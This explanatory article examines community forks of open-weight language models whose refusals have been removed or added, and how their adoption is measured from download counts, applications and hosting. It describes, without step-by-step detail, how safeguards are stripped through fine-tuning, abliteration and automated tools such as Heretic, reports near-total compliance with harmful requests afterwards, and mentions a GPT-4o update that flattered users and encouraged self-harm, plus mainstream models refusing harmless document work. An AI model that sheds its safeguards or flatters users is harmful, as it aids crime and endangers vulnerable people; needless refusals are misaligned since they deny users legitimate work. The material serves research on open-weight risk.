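# Adoption of safety-modified community forks of open-weight AI models

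## What is a safety-modified fork of an open-weight model?

A safety-modified fork is a copy of a downloadable AI model that someone other than the developer has altered to refuse more or fewer requests and then published online. The best-known forks refuse fewer, and their makers tend to label them "uncensored". Usually the original also stays online and both are free, so people can choose either.

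An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and its weights (also called parameters) are the numbers that set how much each connection in those layers counts. The developer's software finds these numbers by running the model on examples and adjusting them after each mistake. Some developers keep the finished weights on their own servers and let customers use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most of the leading models that people call "open source" are only open-weight, because the developer publishes the weights without the training data or the training pipeline. Anyone who wants to change such a model therefore has to start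 from the finished weights.

### Where refusals come from

Developers train a model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns language, facts and skills from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to refuse requests.

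In post-training, developers make the base model fit for use by training it further on smaller sets of chosen examples and rewarding the answers that people prefer. This stage needs far less computing than training the base model but a lot of human labour, and most refusals come from it. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, describes legions of workers who instruct models when and how to refuse. Refusals are therefore learned, and they are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. Developers can also add a filter, a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks the harmful ones. "Safeguard" covers both the training and the filter.

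Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training and that it is hard to remove afterwards. A fork that removes the refusals therefore leaves that knowledge in place. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes this as a distinction between capability, which limits what a model could tell a terrorist, and disposition, which determines what it will tell.

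A developer can get round this by keeping dangerous material out of the pre-training data, so that the model has no dangerous knowledge for a modifier to unlock. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) ranks such filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. However, Casper and colleagues report mixed experimental results. Filtering sharply reduced models' knowledge of biological risks in some studies, but one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss models was ineffective. They also report that filtering does not give lasting protection against simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

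### Why a developer cannot recall a copy

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company. If OpenAI stopped offering that model for download, copies that others had already downloaded would still work. Some releases have no central page to take down. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B in its 2024 report on open weights. The French company Mistral AI published that model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

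Updates have the same problem. Tse and colleagues observe that a company that hosts its model can fix a flaw for everyone at once, whereas a fix to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers adopt it. The closest thing to an update notice is a link from an old model's page to a newer version. *Model Cards*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a site that hosts models for download), explains how uploaders can add one. Someone who downloaded the old model a year ago will see the link only if they return to the page.

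### From a release to an application

For example, a hypothetical company called Alder might publish a chat model, Heron, with eight billion weights. The original model, as Alder publishes it, is called the upstream release. Alder stores each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the file is about 16 gigabytes, which is more than many home graphics cards can hold.

A hobbyist named Mara downloads Heron and publishes a version that refuses less. Her version is a fork, a modified copy published by someone other than the original developer. It is also a fine-tune, meaning she trained the existing model further on data she chose. A fork can also be an adapter, a small file of extra weights that users load on top of the original, or a merge, which blends the weights of two or more models into one.

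Mara's fork is still 16 gigabytes. A third person converts it into a quantised copy, which stores each weight at lower precision. At 4 bits per weight, the file shrinks to about 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. Quantisation can reduce accuracy somewhat, though Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, judges that quantised models generally stay good enough for most practical purposes. The third person is a repackager, someone who converts models into formats that are easier to run, without changing their behaviour on purpose. Repackaging therefore leaves Heron's refusals in a copy of Heron, but doesn't restore whatever Mara removed from the fork. Hugging Face encourages uploaders to put quantised versions in a separate repository (a page with its own files) so that people with modest hardware can use the model.

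Finally, a programmer builds a story-writing application that downloads the 4-gigabyte file during installation. People who use the application may never hear of Mara or Alder.

Real chains look much like this. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traces forks from the base model to the finished application and finds that the people who make forks are mostly not the people who repackage them. If Mara deletes her fork, the repackaged copy stays up. If Alder releases a better Heron, it doesn't reach the user of the story application until Mara modifies it, the repackager converts her new fork and the programmer adds it to the application.

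Hugging Face records whether a model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised version of another model. These records rely largely on what uploaders declare, and none of the four labels shows whether the safeguards changed. For example, a fine-tune that improves Heron's Icelandic gets the same label as Mara's fine-tune.

### Three kinds of change

Mara's fork is a safeguard-removed fork because she removed safeguards against harm. The definition depends on intent, since safeguards can also weaken by accident, and 10a Labs counts only deliberate removal. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's refusals. The Icelandic fine-tune might well refuse less than Heron does, though nobody intended that.

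Removing safeguards is a matter of degree. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied, fully or partly, with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified ones, with their safeguards intact, complied with 19.2%. An "uncensored" model may therefore still refuse some requests. Sources disagree about whether removal damages the rest of the model. Sokhansanj concludes from earlier studies that general performance did not fall substantially, while *Guardrails Under Test* warns of measurable degradation and of results that become uncertain for the largest models. Any degradation matters for adoption because users who seldom meet a refusal have less reason to choose a fork that answers everything slightly worse.

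A safeguard-added fork, in contrast, has been changed to refuse harmful requests more reliably or to make its refusals harder to remove. A guard model serves much the same purpose, but it is not a fork, because it is a separate model that screens the main model's inputs and outputs without changing its weights. Neither can constrain a user who does not want it. Casper and colleagues argue that anyone who has the model can trivially disable external filters, and that enough further training can undo any safeguard in the weights, so tamper resistance can only make removal more laborious. The most likely users of added safeguards are therefore people who want them for their own reasons, such as a firm that offers a chatbot to the public.

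A fork can also remove political censorship, which a developer may introduce by training a model to avoid or slant its answers on subjects that a government restricts. Such a fork can still refuse to help build a bomb. Its users want straight answers about a massacre or a head of state, and they may not object to the other safeguards.

The word "uncensored" covers both this last kind of fork and Mara's. The maker of one widely used removal tool advertises it as "censorship removal", but 10a Labs describes it as removing safety guardrails. In research, Sokhansanj also uses "safety-modified" and "uncensored" interchangeably, and he based his unsafe test requests on concerns in both the European Union's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI. A request that breaks a Chinese content rule may be an ordinary political question in Europe, so a high score on such a test does not by itself show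 which kind of refusal was removed.

The confusion is somewhat understandable, because a model that declines to discuss a banned subject and one that declines to explain a poison are both producing a trained refusal, and a change that suppresses refusals in general can remove both. But where censorship takes the form of a fluent, one-sided answer, there is no refusal to suppress, and an "uncensored" fork may still give the official position. This makes adoption harder to interpret, because the label does not show whether users chose the fork for fewer limits on harm, for political candour, or because the original kept refusing harmless requests.

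### From 2023 to the automated tools

The first openly "uncensored" chat models reached a wide audience in mid-2023. Hot Air's *The "threat" of unmoderated chatbots* (2023), a post on an opinion blog, quotes a New York Times report from that July on a new wave of chatbots without many of the usual guardrails. Eric Hartford, a developer behind one of them, WizardLM-Uncensored, wrote, "This is about ownership and control". A summary of the same report by the First Amendment Coalition, a free-speech group, lists fears of child sexual abuse material, hate and lies, and cites the psychologist Gary Marcus on how easily someone could retrain such a chatbot for a campaign of falsehoods.

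For the next two years, making a fork of this kind took time and specialist knowledge. Since late 2025, automated tools have made removing safeguards cheap and quick. 10a Labs dates the change to November 2025, when one new tool accounted for over half of that month's new models with safeguards removed. The argument has changed less than the technology. The tool's developer told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable for an AI model to answer, and that allowing only the powerful to have unrestricted models would lock in their power. The same report, carried by WXXI News, describes a user in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model. It also describes more respectable uses, such as security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

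### Available is not the same as adopted

Cheap tools make it likely that a fork of a given model exists, but not that anybody uses it. A fork is available to the extent that people can find, download and run it. 10a Labs argue that a model nobody has quantised and mirrored is hardly available at scale to application developers. GitHub made the point more generally in a comment to NTIA on open weights: "Even for content posted publicly on the internet, the default state is obscurity."

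Adoption means that people run the fork or, in the stronger sense, that they run it *instead of* the original. Evidence of the first is easy to mistake for evidence of the second. Hugging Face counts downloads, and Sokhansanj warns that these track the volume of distribution and not the number of users, since one person who starts a fresh cloud machine every morning may download the same file each time. Even a new user of Mara's fork is not necessarily a loss to Alder. That user may have dropped Heron for the fork, may use Heron for office work and the fork for fiction, or may be someone who would not have used Heron at all because of its refusals. Only in the first case has the fork replaced the original, and download counts do not distinguish these cases.

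## How can anyone tell how much a fork is used?

A downloaded fork can run offline, and neither its maker nor the site that hosted it learns how much it is used. Researchers therefore estimate use indirectly from downloads, "likes" on the model's page, applications that run the model, and traffic through services that host models for other people. Download counts are the easiest to obtain because Hugging Face publishes one for every model.

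### What Hugging Face counts

A model often comes as several files, so counting requests for every file would record one download several times. Hugging Face's documentation page *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts only requests for certain "query files". By default, the query file is a small settings file, according to a contributor to the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*. A download that fetches the weights without the settings file isn't counted, so a model that people use can show zero downloads.

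For GGUF, a file format common among quantised models, each file downloaded counts separately. If a repackager offers the fork by Mara, the hypothetical hobbyist, as three GGUF files at different levels of precision, a user who tries all three adds three downloads. A user who takes Mara's own 16-gigabyte version adds one.

Even the all-time download totals can fall. In another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users found that the totals for several models had dropped overnight. Contributors could not establish whether this was a bug or a correction.

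Automated software can push the download count far above the number of users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models. Its automatic tests download OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses. The count can also be far too low. A company may download a fork once and copy it to five hundred machines, and a hobbyist may run the same file for two years.

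Hugging Face's download counts also leave out downloads from other hubs. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of 11,598 "uncensored" language models on Hugging Face and found 3,826 of them, or 33%, on at least one of five smaller hubs.

### Likes and hosted traffic

Likes avoid the problem of automated downloads, but few users leave them. The models on Lin and colleagues' list average 15,461 downloads and 7 likes. Rankings by likes also differ from rankings by downloads. WizardLM-13B-Uncensored, one of Eric Hartford's forks from 2023, is tenth by likes with 585 but is not in the top ten by downloads. GPT-Neo 1.3B, an older research model, has 10 million downloads but fewer likes than Hartford's fork. Likes probably reflect the enthusiasm of people who browse model pages, and they don't count anyone who gets a model through an application.

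Hosted use is the largest gap in download counts. When a company runs a fork on its own servers, one download can serve thousands of people. Lin and colleagues describe an erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users, whose operator had renamed two repackaged forks. Those users would not add to either fork's download count.

Some hosting services publish their traffic. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from many companies, ranks models by use. Longpre and colleagues found that its range of models and user base were too limited, and that it favours models no other service offers. This bias makes it a poor source for comparing the use of a fork with that of its original. If only one company hosts a fork, all the fork's hosted traffic may pass through OpenRouter, while users of the original can choose from a dozen other services.

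### Five years of downloads

The most complete record of downloads comes from Longpre and colleagues, four of whom work at Hugging Face. The site publishes recent downloads for each model, but they had access to its internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per model per day, which removes most of the repetition within a day. This method would still count the user in Sokhansanj's example, who starts a fresh cloud machine every morning, 365 times a year.

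They then dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads. This removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on Hugging Face, but the 851,000 that remained accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

Old models also complicate download counts. Raw counts show a disproportionate number of downloads for models from before 2023, and Longpre and colleagues attribute many of these to outdated software that keeps loading a model without using it. Their main analysis therefore counts a download only if it took place within a year of the model's creation. When they removed this limit in a revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, old models for search and classification made up much more of the total. The main trend stayed the same with a six-month limit, with downloads spreading across more developers until 2024 and beginning to concentrate again in 2025.

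Those tests concern concentration, but the window could still distort a comparison between forks and originals. Suppose Alder released Heron in January 2024 and Mara published her fork in March 2025. In April 2025, the window would exclude every download of Heron and include every download of the fork. An original that is still popular after a year would seem to have lost its users to its forks.

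The record also leaves out models deleted, renamed or made private before the researchers collected their data. If forks with their safeguards removed disappear more often than other models, which seems likely given the objections to them, the record understates their past use.

### Who gets the credit?

When someone downloads a fork, a researcher can credit the download to the fork or to the model it came from. Longpre and colleagues do both, in different analyses. To credit the base model, they follow the recorded links from each model to its parent until they reach one with no recorded parent. If a merge has several parents, the first one listed gets all the credit. If a fork has no recorded parent, it keeps the credit for its own downloads.

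Suppose that in one month people download the following copies:

| Copy | Downloads |
|---|---|
| Heron, from Alder's page | 100 |
| Quantised copy of Heron | 300 |
| Mara's fork, from her page | 20 |
| Quantised copy of Mara's fork | 60 |

If a researcher counts each page's downloads separately, the repackagers have 360 of the 480 and Alder has only 100. If the researcher credits every download to the base model, Alder has all 480 and Mara has none. Neither count shows how many people chose Mara's change. For that, the researcher has to group the copies by behaviour, which gives 80 downloads without Heron's safeguards and 400 with them.

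Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues attribute 16.4% of downloads to lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models, and 9.6% to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Three repackaging groups together account for over 22% of recent downloads. Counting every copy outside the developer's own page as a rival fork would greatly overstate how many users the original developers had lost.

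### A baseline for derivatives

Hugging Face's records of how models derive from each other are incomplete, so Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to trace the origins of a smaller sample. They took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, a total of 2,875 models that accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Within this sample, fine-tuned models received 21% of downloads, models with continued pre-training 16% and quantised copies 4%. Another 7% went to models that had been modified two or more times.

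These shares are approximate. The revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* repeats them in a diagram's caption, but the diagram's labels give 14.4% for fine-tuning and 2.3% for quantisation. The 4% for quantisation is also probably too low for current use, since models that use quantisation rose from 1.1% of the sample's downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025.

The baseline covers derivatives of every kind, including image and speech models. The annotators recorded how developers had changed a model, but not whether it still refused any requests. To enter the sample, a fork also had to be among the 200 most downloaded models on the whole site for at least one week, and most forks never rank near the top 200. The baseline shows that people routinely download modified models, so users do not insist on the developer's own copy.

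### How Lin and colleagues labelled 11,598 models

Lin and colleagues wanted to find the language models on Hugging Face that lack safeguards. The site hosted about 700,000 of them, and installing them all at ten minutes each would have taken about 13 years, so they decided to infer from each model's page whether it lacked safeguards.

They first gathered 17,104 candidates, mostly by searching for 15 terms such as "uncensored". They then drew a network that joins each model to the models and datasets from which its maker built it. As examples to learn from, they used 1,218 models that a directory or the model's own page called uncensored, and 1,218 whose developers claimed to have trained them for safety. A program called a graph attention network extended these labels to the rest. For each model *v*, it computes

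$$h'_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} \alpha_{vu} W h_u$$

Here *N(v)* is the set of *v*'s neighbours in the network, and *h<sub>u</sub>* is a list of numbers that encodes the page of neighbour *u*. During training, the program learns the matrix *W* and the rule that sets the weights *α<sub>vu</sub>*, which add up to 1 for each model. A final step converts the result into probabilities for "censored" and "uncensored", and the program assigns the more probable label. A model with an uninformative page can therefore get the label "uncensored" because of the data its maker used.

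The program correctly classified about 99% of the labelled models that the researchers had held back from training. However, the researchers had taken those labels from model pages too, so this result shows agreement with what uploaders write. In one error, the program labelled Llama-3.2-1B, an original release that Meta had trained for safety, as uncensored because its page carries a warning about unpredictable output.

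Lin and colleagues also tested behaviour by giving 55 harmful requests to each of 106 models, 84 labelled "uncensored" and 22 without that label. They drew 12 models for each of four ways of making an uncensored model and added the models these were derived from. The models labelled "uncensored" answered 69.3% of the requests without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 23.1% for the others. The researchers conclude that all 84 labels were correct.

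That is good evidence that the labelled models will produce harmful content, but much weaker evidence that anyone removed safeguards from them. Lin and colleagues define an uncensored model as one without proper safeguards, so a base model that never had any also fits the definition and passes the test. They note, for example, that Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-v0.1 has no moderation mechanisms.

The figure of 11,598 is also higher than the number of different forks, because about 75% of the models are compressed copies, nearly all of them quantised, and a single fork may be listed several times. Compression changed little in the behaviour test, where the compressed copies answered 68.1% of the harmful requests and the models they were made from answered 71.9%. The copies still belong in a count of downloads.

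### Correcting the total

The 11,598 models on the list average 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. That total includes more than downloads of models with their safeguards removed, because seven of the ten most downloaded models on the list are original releases from Mistral AI and the research group EleutherAI.

| Original release | Developer | Downloads (millions) |
|---|---|---|
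| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Mistral AI | 20.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | Mistral AI | 12.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Mistral AI | 10.5 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | EleutherAI | 10.0 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | EleutherAI | 8.5 |
| GPT-J 6B | EleutherAI | 5.9 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | EleutherAI | 5.7 |
| Total | | 72.6 |

These seven account for 40% of total downloads. Without them, about 107 million downloads remain, and the average falls from 15,461 to about 9,200. The study's best-known figure, over 19 million downloads for a single uncensored model, is for Mistral-7B-v0.1, so it measures the popularity of an upstream release.

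Some of the EleutherAI downloads may come from automated software, which keeps loading old models like these, rather than from people. Lin and colleagues date the first uncensored models, including EleutherAI's GPT-J, to 2 March 2022. But Longpre and colleagues mention that Hugging Face did not record models' creation dates before 2022, so that date is probably when the records began.

The remaining 107 million is still not an exact count of downloads of safeguard-removed forks. It includes 12.5 million downloads of the other three models in the top ten (Zephyr, Pygmalion and StarChat), which are fine-tunes, but their makers probably did not remove safeguards from all three. Another model on the list, Nous-Capybara-7B-V1.9, is an uncensored fork of Mistral-7B-v0.1, fine-tuned on data without refusals, but the original had no safeguards to remove.

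Even the corrected average number of downloads is unrepresentative of most models. Only 7.9% of the 11,598 models have more than 10,000 downloads, so a small number of popular ones account for much of the total.

### Counting applications

An application is better evidence of use than a download, because somebody has chosen the model and built something with it. Lin and colleagues collected 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services and kept 188 after checking what they offered. Using settings pages, online discussions and network traffic, they could identify the underlying models for only 65 of the 188. At least one model on the uncensored list was offered by 52 of those 65. The 123 applications whose models they could not identify may run forks, originals or closed models.

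Of the 52 applications, 71% also offered a closed model or one with safeguards. The count therefore does not show which model customers prefer, or whether most customers ever select the uncensored one.

The researchers searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for the names of the models on their list and found 229 applications that use them. They judged 14 of these malicious, while most of the others had harmless purposes. An application on GitHub may have no users besides its author, and the search also carried over the labelling problem. One of the 14 imitates Hitler, but its maker built it by training Pythia, an original EleutherAI model, on Hitler's speeches, so it isn't evidence of demand for a published fork.

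### How to read a figure for a fork

A fork's download figure is most useful when compared with the figure for its upstream release, from the same counter and over the same dates, with quantised copies included on both sides. In the Heron example, Mara's total is a fifth of Alder's. Comparing only the quantised copy of her fork with Heron's own page alone would give three fifths.

Totals from different studies are seldom comparable. Dividing the corrected 107 million by the 2.2 billion downloads that Longpre and colleagues analysed gives 5%, which is not a reliable estimate of such forks' share of the hub. The 2.2 billion leaves out repeat downloads within a day and covers models of every kind, while Lin and colleagues used Hugging Face's ordinary totals for language models. The studies also use different definitions. 10a Labs counts only deliberate removal, so its numbers should be lower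 than those of Lin and colleagues even for the same models.

Large differences in downloads are more reliable than small ones. An original with fifty times the downloads of its forks is probably used more, even allowing for repeat downloads and hubs missing from the count. With only twice the downloads, it might not be. A single popular application that hosts a fork could make up the difference in use while adding at most one download.

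## How widely used are language-model forks with safeguards removed?

By September 2025, thousands of language-model forks with their safeguards removed had together been downloaded about as often as one popular original model. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or pages contained words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "jailbreak", and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million tracked downloads in total. Alibaba's chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 38.4 million downloads by itself.

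Even this comparison overstates the forks' relative popularity, because the 43.1 million includes downloads of quantised copies, whereas the 38.4 million covers only Alibaba's own page for one of its many models. Sokhansanj could not get counts for 837 of the repositories (9.7%), but if those averaged as many downloads as the rest, the total would rise only to about 48 million.

His search missed any fork whose maker avoided the usual words. It may also have counted models with their safeguards intact, because he included the terms "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed", which can describe such models.

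### A few accounts serve most of the downloads

Five accounts served 60.6% of the tracked downloads, and twenty served 85.8%. (The article's abstract attributes the 60.6% to the top 5% of providers, but that would be about 65 accounts, whose share must be higher than the top twenty's 85.8%.) The other 1,283 accounts served about 6 million downloads across nearly 4,000 repositories, or roughly 1,500 per repository.

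The largest account, which belongs to a repackager, hosted 18.5% of the repositories and served 21.5% of the downloads. Some of the concentration therefore reflects where people get their copies and is weak evidence of whose modifications they prefer.

Sokhansanj also estimates that quantised (compressed) copies made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads, and he concludes that most users prefer full-precision models. This is hard to reconcile with the repackager's 21.5% share, since 10a Labs list the same account as the largest publisher of compressed copies. Sokhansanj inferred quantisation from labels and treated unlabelled models as full precision, so he probably underestimated how many people download quantised copies.

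### Do the forks do what their labels promise?

In the test described earlier, 20 modified models complied with 80.0% of 50 unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the five original models. The gap was narrowest for requests to produce biased material and widest for plainly harmful instructions, such as requests for fraud scripts, where compliance rose from almost zero to over 75%. About 3% of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense, while the original models produced none.

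The 80.0% is not the rate that a typical downloader would get, because Sokhansanj chose the forks with a script that favoured large and recent models from each family, regardless of how many people had downloaded them. Part of the gap between the forks and the originals may also come from differences between model families, since the five originals do not match the 20 forks. For example, he tested forks of Falcon and GLM but neither original. One original, a DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%.

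GPT-5 sorted the answers into categories, and its labels matched Sokhansanj's own ratings on 99.3% of a sample of 300, so the scoring was consistent but still depended on one person's standards. He measured whether a model answered, not whether the answer would work.

Forks made with newer tools may refuse even less. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) describes a test in which Alice, an AI security company, used an automated tool called Heretic to remove the safeguards from six models. The modified models complied with 96–100% of 110 dangerous requests. Alice sells safety testing, so it has an interest in an alarming result, but Anthropic reported something similar for GLM-5.3, a recent Chinese open-weight model. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that, with its restrictions removed, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request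 in one set of tests.

### How have the numbers changed since?

A tool called Heretic drove the surge in new forks that began in November 2025. Before its release, makers published about 89 original uncensored models a month, by 10a Labs' count. In the four and a half months afterwards, they published about 338 a month, and the number of accounts making them grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055. Of the makers, 61% have published only one such model.

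Counts of the total differ widely because each relies on different search terms:

| Date | Source | What the count covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Language-model repositories that match safety-related keywords | 8,608 |
| March 2026 | 10a Labs | Repositories linked to deliberate removal, including copies, merges and 178 datasets | 12,360 |
| May 2026 | WXXI News | "Abliterated" models | over 6,000 |
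| July 2026 | Stokel-Walker | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" | over 6,500 |

Abliteration is one method of removing refusals by editing a model's weights. The total seems to halve between March and July 2026, but the July figure covers only models with one of three tags. The March figure is also uncertain because GPT-5 classified the repositories and no person checked a sample of its decisions.

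Growth is easier to judge within a single series. The NPR report carried by WXXI News compares its figure of over 6,000 with about 600 in 2024, a tenfold rise. Some of that rise must come from makers switching from fine-tuning to abliteration, which was new in 2024. The monthly rates from 10a Labs, which cover every method, rose nearly fourfold.

These forks are still a tiny share of the models on Hugging Face. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models, found 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026. 10a Labs' count, which ended about a week later, equals 0.46% of that total.

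Uncensored forks are also a small share of the derivatives of any one model family. Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, quotes a mid-2026 report in which Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. The shares reported by 10a Labs imply that about 3,800 uncensored Qwen repositories existed a few months earlier, or around 2.5% of that number.

More forks need not mean more users, and newer download totals are scarce. The best-known total comes from Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who told the Financial Times that people had used his tool to make more than 3,500 models and had downloaded them 13 million times, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. If he was right, forks made with Heretic had 30% as many downloads within months of its release as Sokhansanj found for all such forks up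 to September 2025.

Nobody appears to have checked Weidmann's figures independently, and he had an interest in showing that his tool was popular. 10a Labs' rates imply only about 800 original Heretic forks by early March 2026. Weidmann's count of 3,500 might be higher because it includes repackaged copies, or because production accelerated again in the spring. Even by his own figures, the average Heretic fork had about 3,700 downloads, fewer than the average of about 5,500 for the repositories that Sokhansanj could track.

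### The most popular forks

A few forks are downloaded far more than the average. A Hugging Face listing from June 2026 shows 437,000 downloads, probably for the previous month, for an uncensored fork of Gemma 4 E4B, one of Google's small open-weight models. That is more than the 395,000 listed for a speech-recognition model on the official page of the Canadian company Cohere. Two other uncensored forks in the listing have 61,900 and about 5,000 downloads.

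For comparison, *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a report compiled from Hugging Face's data, followed 15 notable releases from mid-June to mid-July 2026. They were downloaded 4.3 million times in 30 days from their developers' own pages, an average of about 287,000 each. The Gemma fork would have been above that average. But the 15 releases were new, and some are too large for a home computer, so the comparison shows only that a successful fork's downloads can be of the same order of magnitude as a well-known original's.

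Another popular fork is based on Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model from Alibaba. *what does abliteration actually cost*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the fork has around 216,000 downloads and is one of the most downloaded models from its maker, who has about 7,000 followers on Hugging Face.

None of the studies above compares a fork with its own original over the same period, so they cannot show whether either fork is displacing Google's or Alibaba's own version. Sokhansanj's comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comes closest. That single original nearly equalled the entire collection of forks, which suggests that the originals are far ahead overall.

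Developers can remove a new model's safeguards soon after its release. Weidmann said he had done so for Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its publication. A fork can therefore be available while interest in the original is highest, and users who want fewer refusals no longer have to use an older model.

### Use through hosting services

Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter on 3 October 2025, and argues from this that few people use these forks on someone else's servers.

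That is weak evidence about use, because one model out of 529 could carry a great deal of traffic, and OpenRouter's rankings leave out forks that the service does not offer. People who want an uncensored model may also go to a company that specialises in them. The promotional post *best uncensored ai models 2026* (2026), from the hosting company Featherless, counts 781 models under the "uncensored" filter in the company's catalogue. A model can be listed without anyone running it, but the count does show that OpenRouter's selection is not typical of every host.

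Some companies charge for such models. According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, including both uncensored models and mainstream closed ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Venice.ai commissioned one of its forks from Eric Hartford, who made WizardLM-Uncensored in 2023 and later the widely used Dolphin models. It charges $0.20 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) for its general uncensored model and $0.50 for one intended for role-play. In September 2026, Abliteration.ai began offering hosted models without safeguards for security testing, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*.

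Firms that commission and host these models presumably expect customers, but none of these sources includes customer numbers. The role-play service that Lin and colleagues describe has more than twice as many active users as the average repository in Sokhansanj's count has downloads.

*The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the use of open language models, finds that other usage data correlate strongly with Hugging Face downloads and show the same trends. This gives some support for relying on downloads as a measure of use. However, the finding is about open models in general, and a fork that people reach mainly through one role-play site could easily be an exception.

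### Why people choose these forks

None of these studies surveyed users, so users' reasons have to be inferred from what people build, what they say online and what companies advertise.

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that integrate or recommend an uncensored language model. General chatbots make up 37%, while security tools and programs that process documents make up 16% each. Only 92 of the applications, under 6%, are for sexual role-play or stories. This count probably understates the demand for fiction, because people can write stories with a general chatbot without publishing a program. Venice's separate, more expensive model for role-play also suggests that demand is higher than the count indicates.

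More surprisingly, these forks are also used to process documents. Summarising thousands of files is not obviously dangerous, but a model that refuses to read a police report or a medical record would interrupt the work. Needless refusals like these may explain part of the demand, and the NPR report mentions that users of mainstream chatbots complain about them. Some programmers may also have chosen an uncensored model simply because it was easy to install.

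Security workers use models with safeguards removed because testing a company's defences may require a convincing phishing email or a working attack, which ordinary models often will not help write. The co-founder of Abliteration.ai says that his service lets defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. SC Media reports that some security firms find such models valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models.

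Privacy is a common argument for running an open-weight model at home instead of using a hosted chatbot, since no company sees the conversation. The original model is as private as a fork in this respect. A fork can be more private only during download. Some developers require users to log in and accept conditions before they can get the weights, and Sokhansanj points out that copies from other accounts may not have this requirement. An unmodified copy from a repackager would have the same advantage.

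Some people also want help with crimes. On one cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get round a model's safeguards, and another recommended Heretic. 10a Labs classify 411 of the 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, while Lin and colleagues judged only 14 of 229 (about 6%) malicious. Much of the gap may come from different definitions, since 10a Labs include applications designed for content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", a broader category than crime. Both percentages are shares of applications, not users. The 1,643 applications average about seven stars on GitHub (a star is similar to a like), so many may have hardly any users.

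### Hartford's argument for uncensored models

Hartford made the case for these forks in a May 2023 blog post, *Uncensored Models*. Many open models at the time were trained on ChatGPT's answers and learned its refusals too. Hartford argued that those refusals reflected American popular culture and progressive politics, and that other countries, religions and political groups should be able to have models that suit them.

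Hartford also argued that refusals get in the way of legitimate uses, such as writing a novel whose characters do terrible things or asking out of curiosity how a bomb works, which is not illegal. He said a model on his own computer should do what he wants, as his car, knife and toaster do.

His last argument, a technical one, was that people who want to choose their own rules need a model that follows instructions but has no rules yet, so that they can add the ones they want. On this view, an uncensored model is a starting point for many differently restricted models. Abliteration.ai sells something close to this, since its customers can set their own limits in a separate moderation layer.

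Weidmann later defended Heretic in similar terms. He told NPR that AI models are tools, comparable to a search engine, and told Stokel-Walker that removing the safeguards "turns a model into an answering machine".

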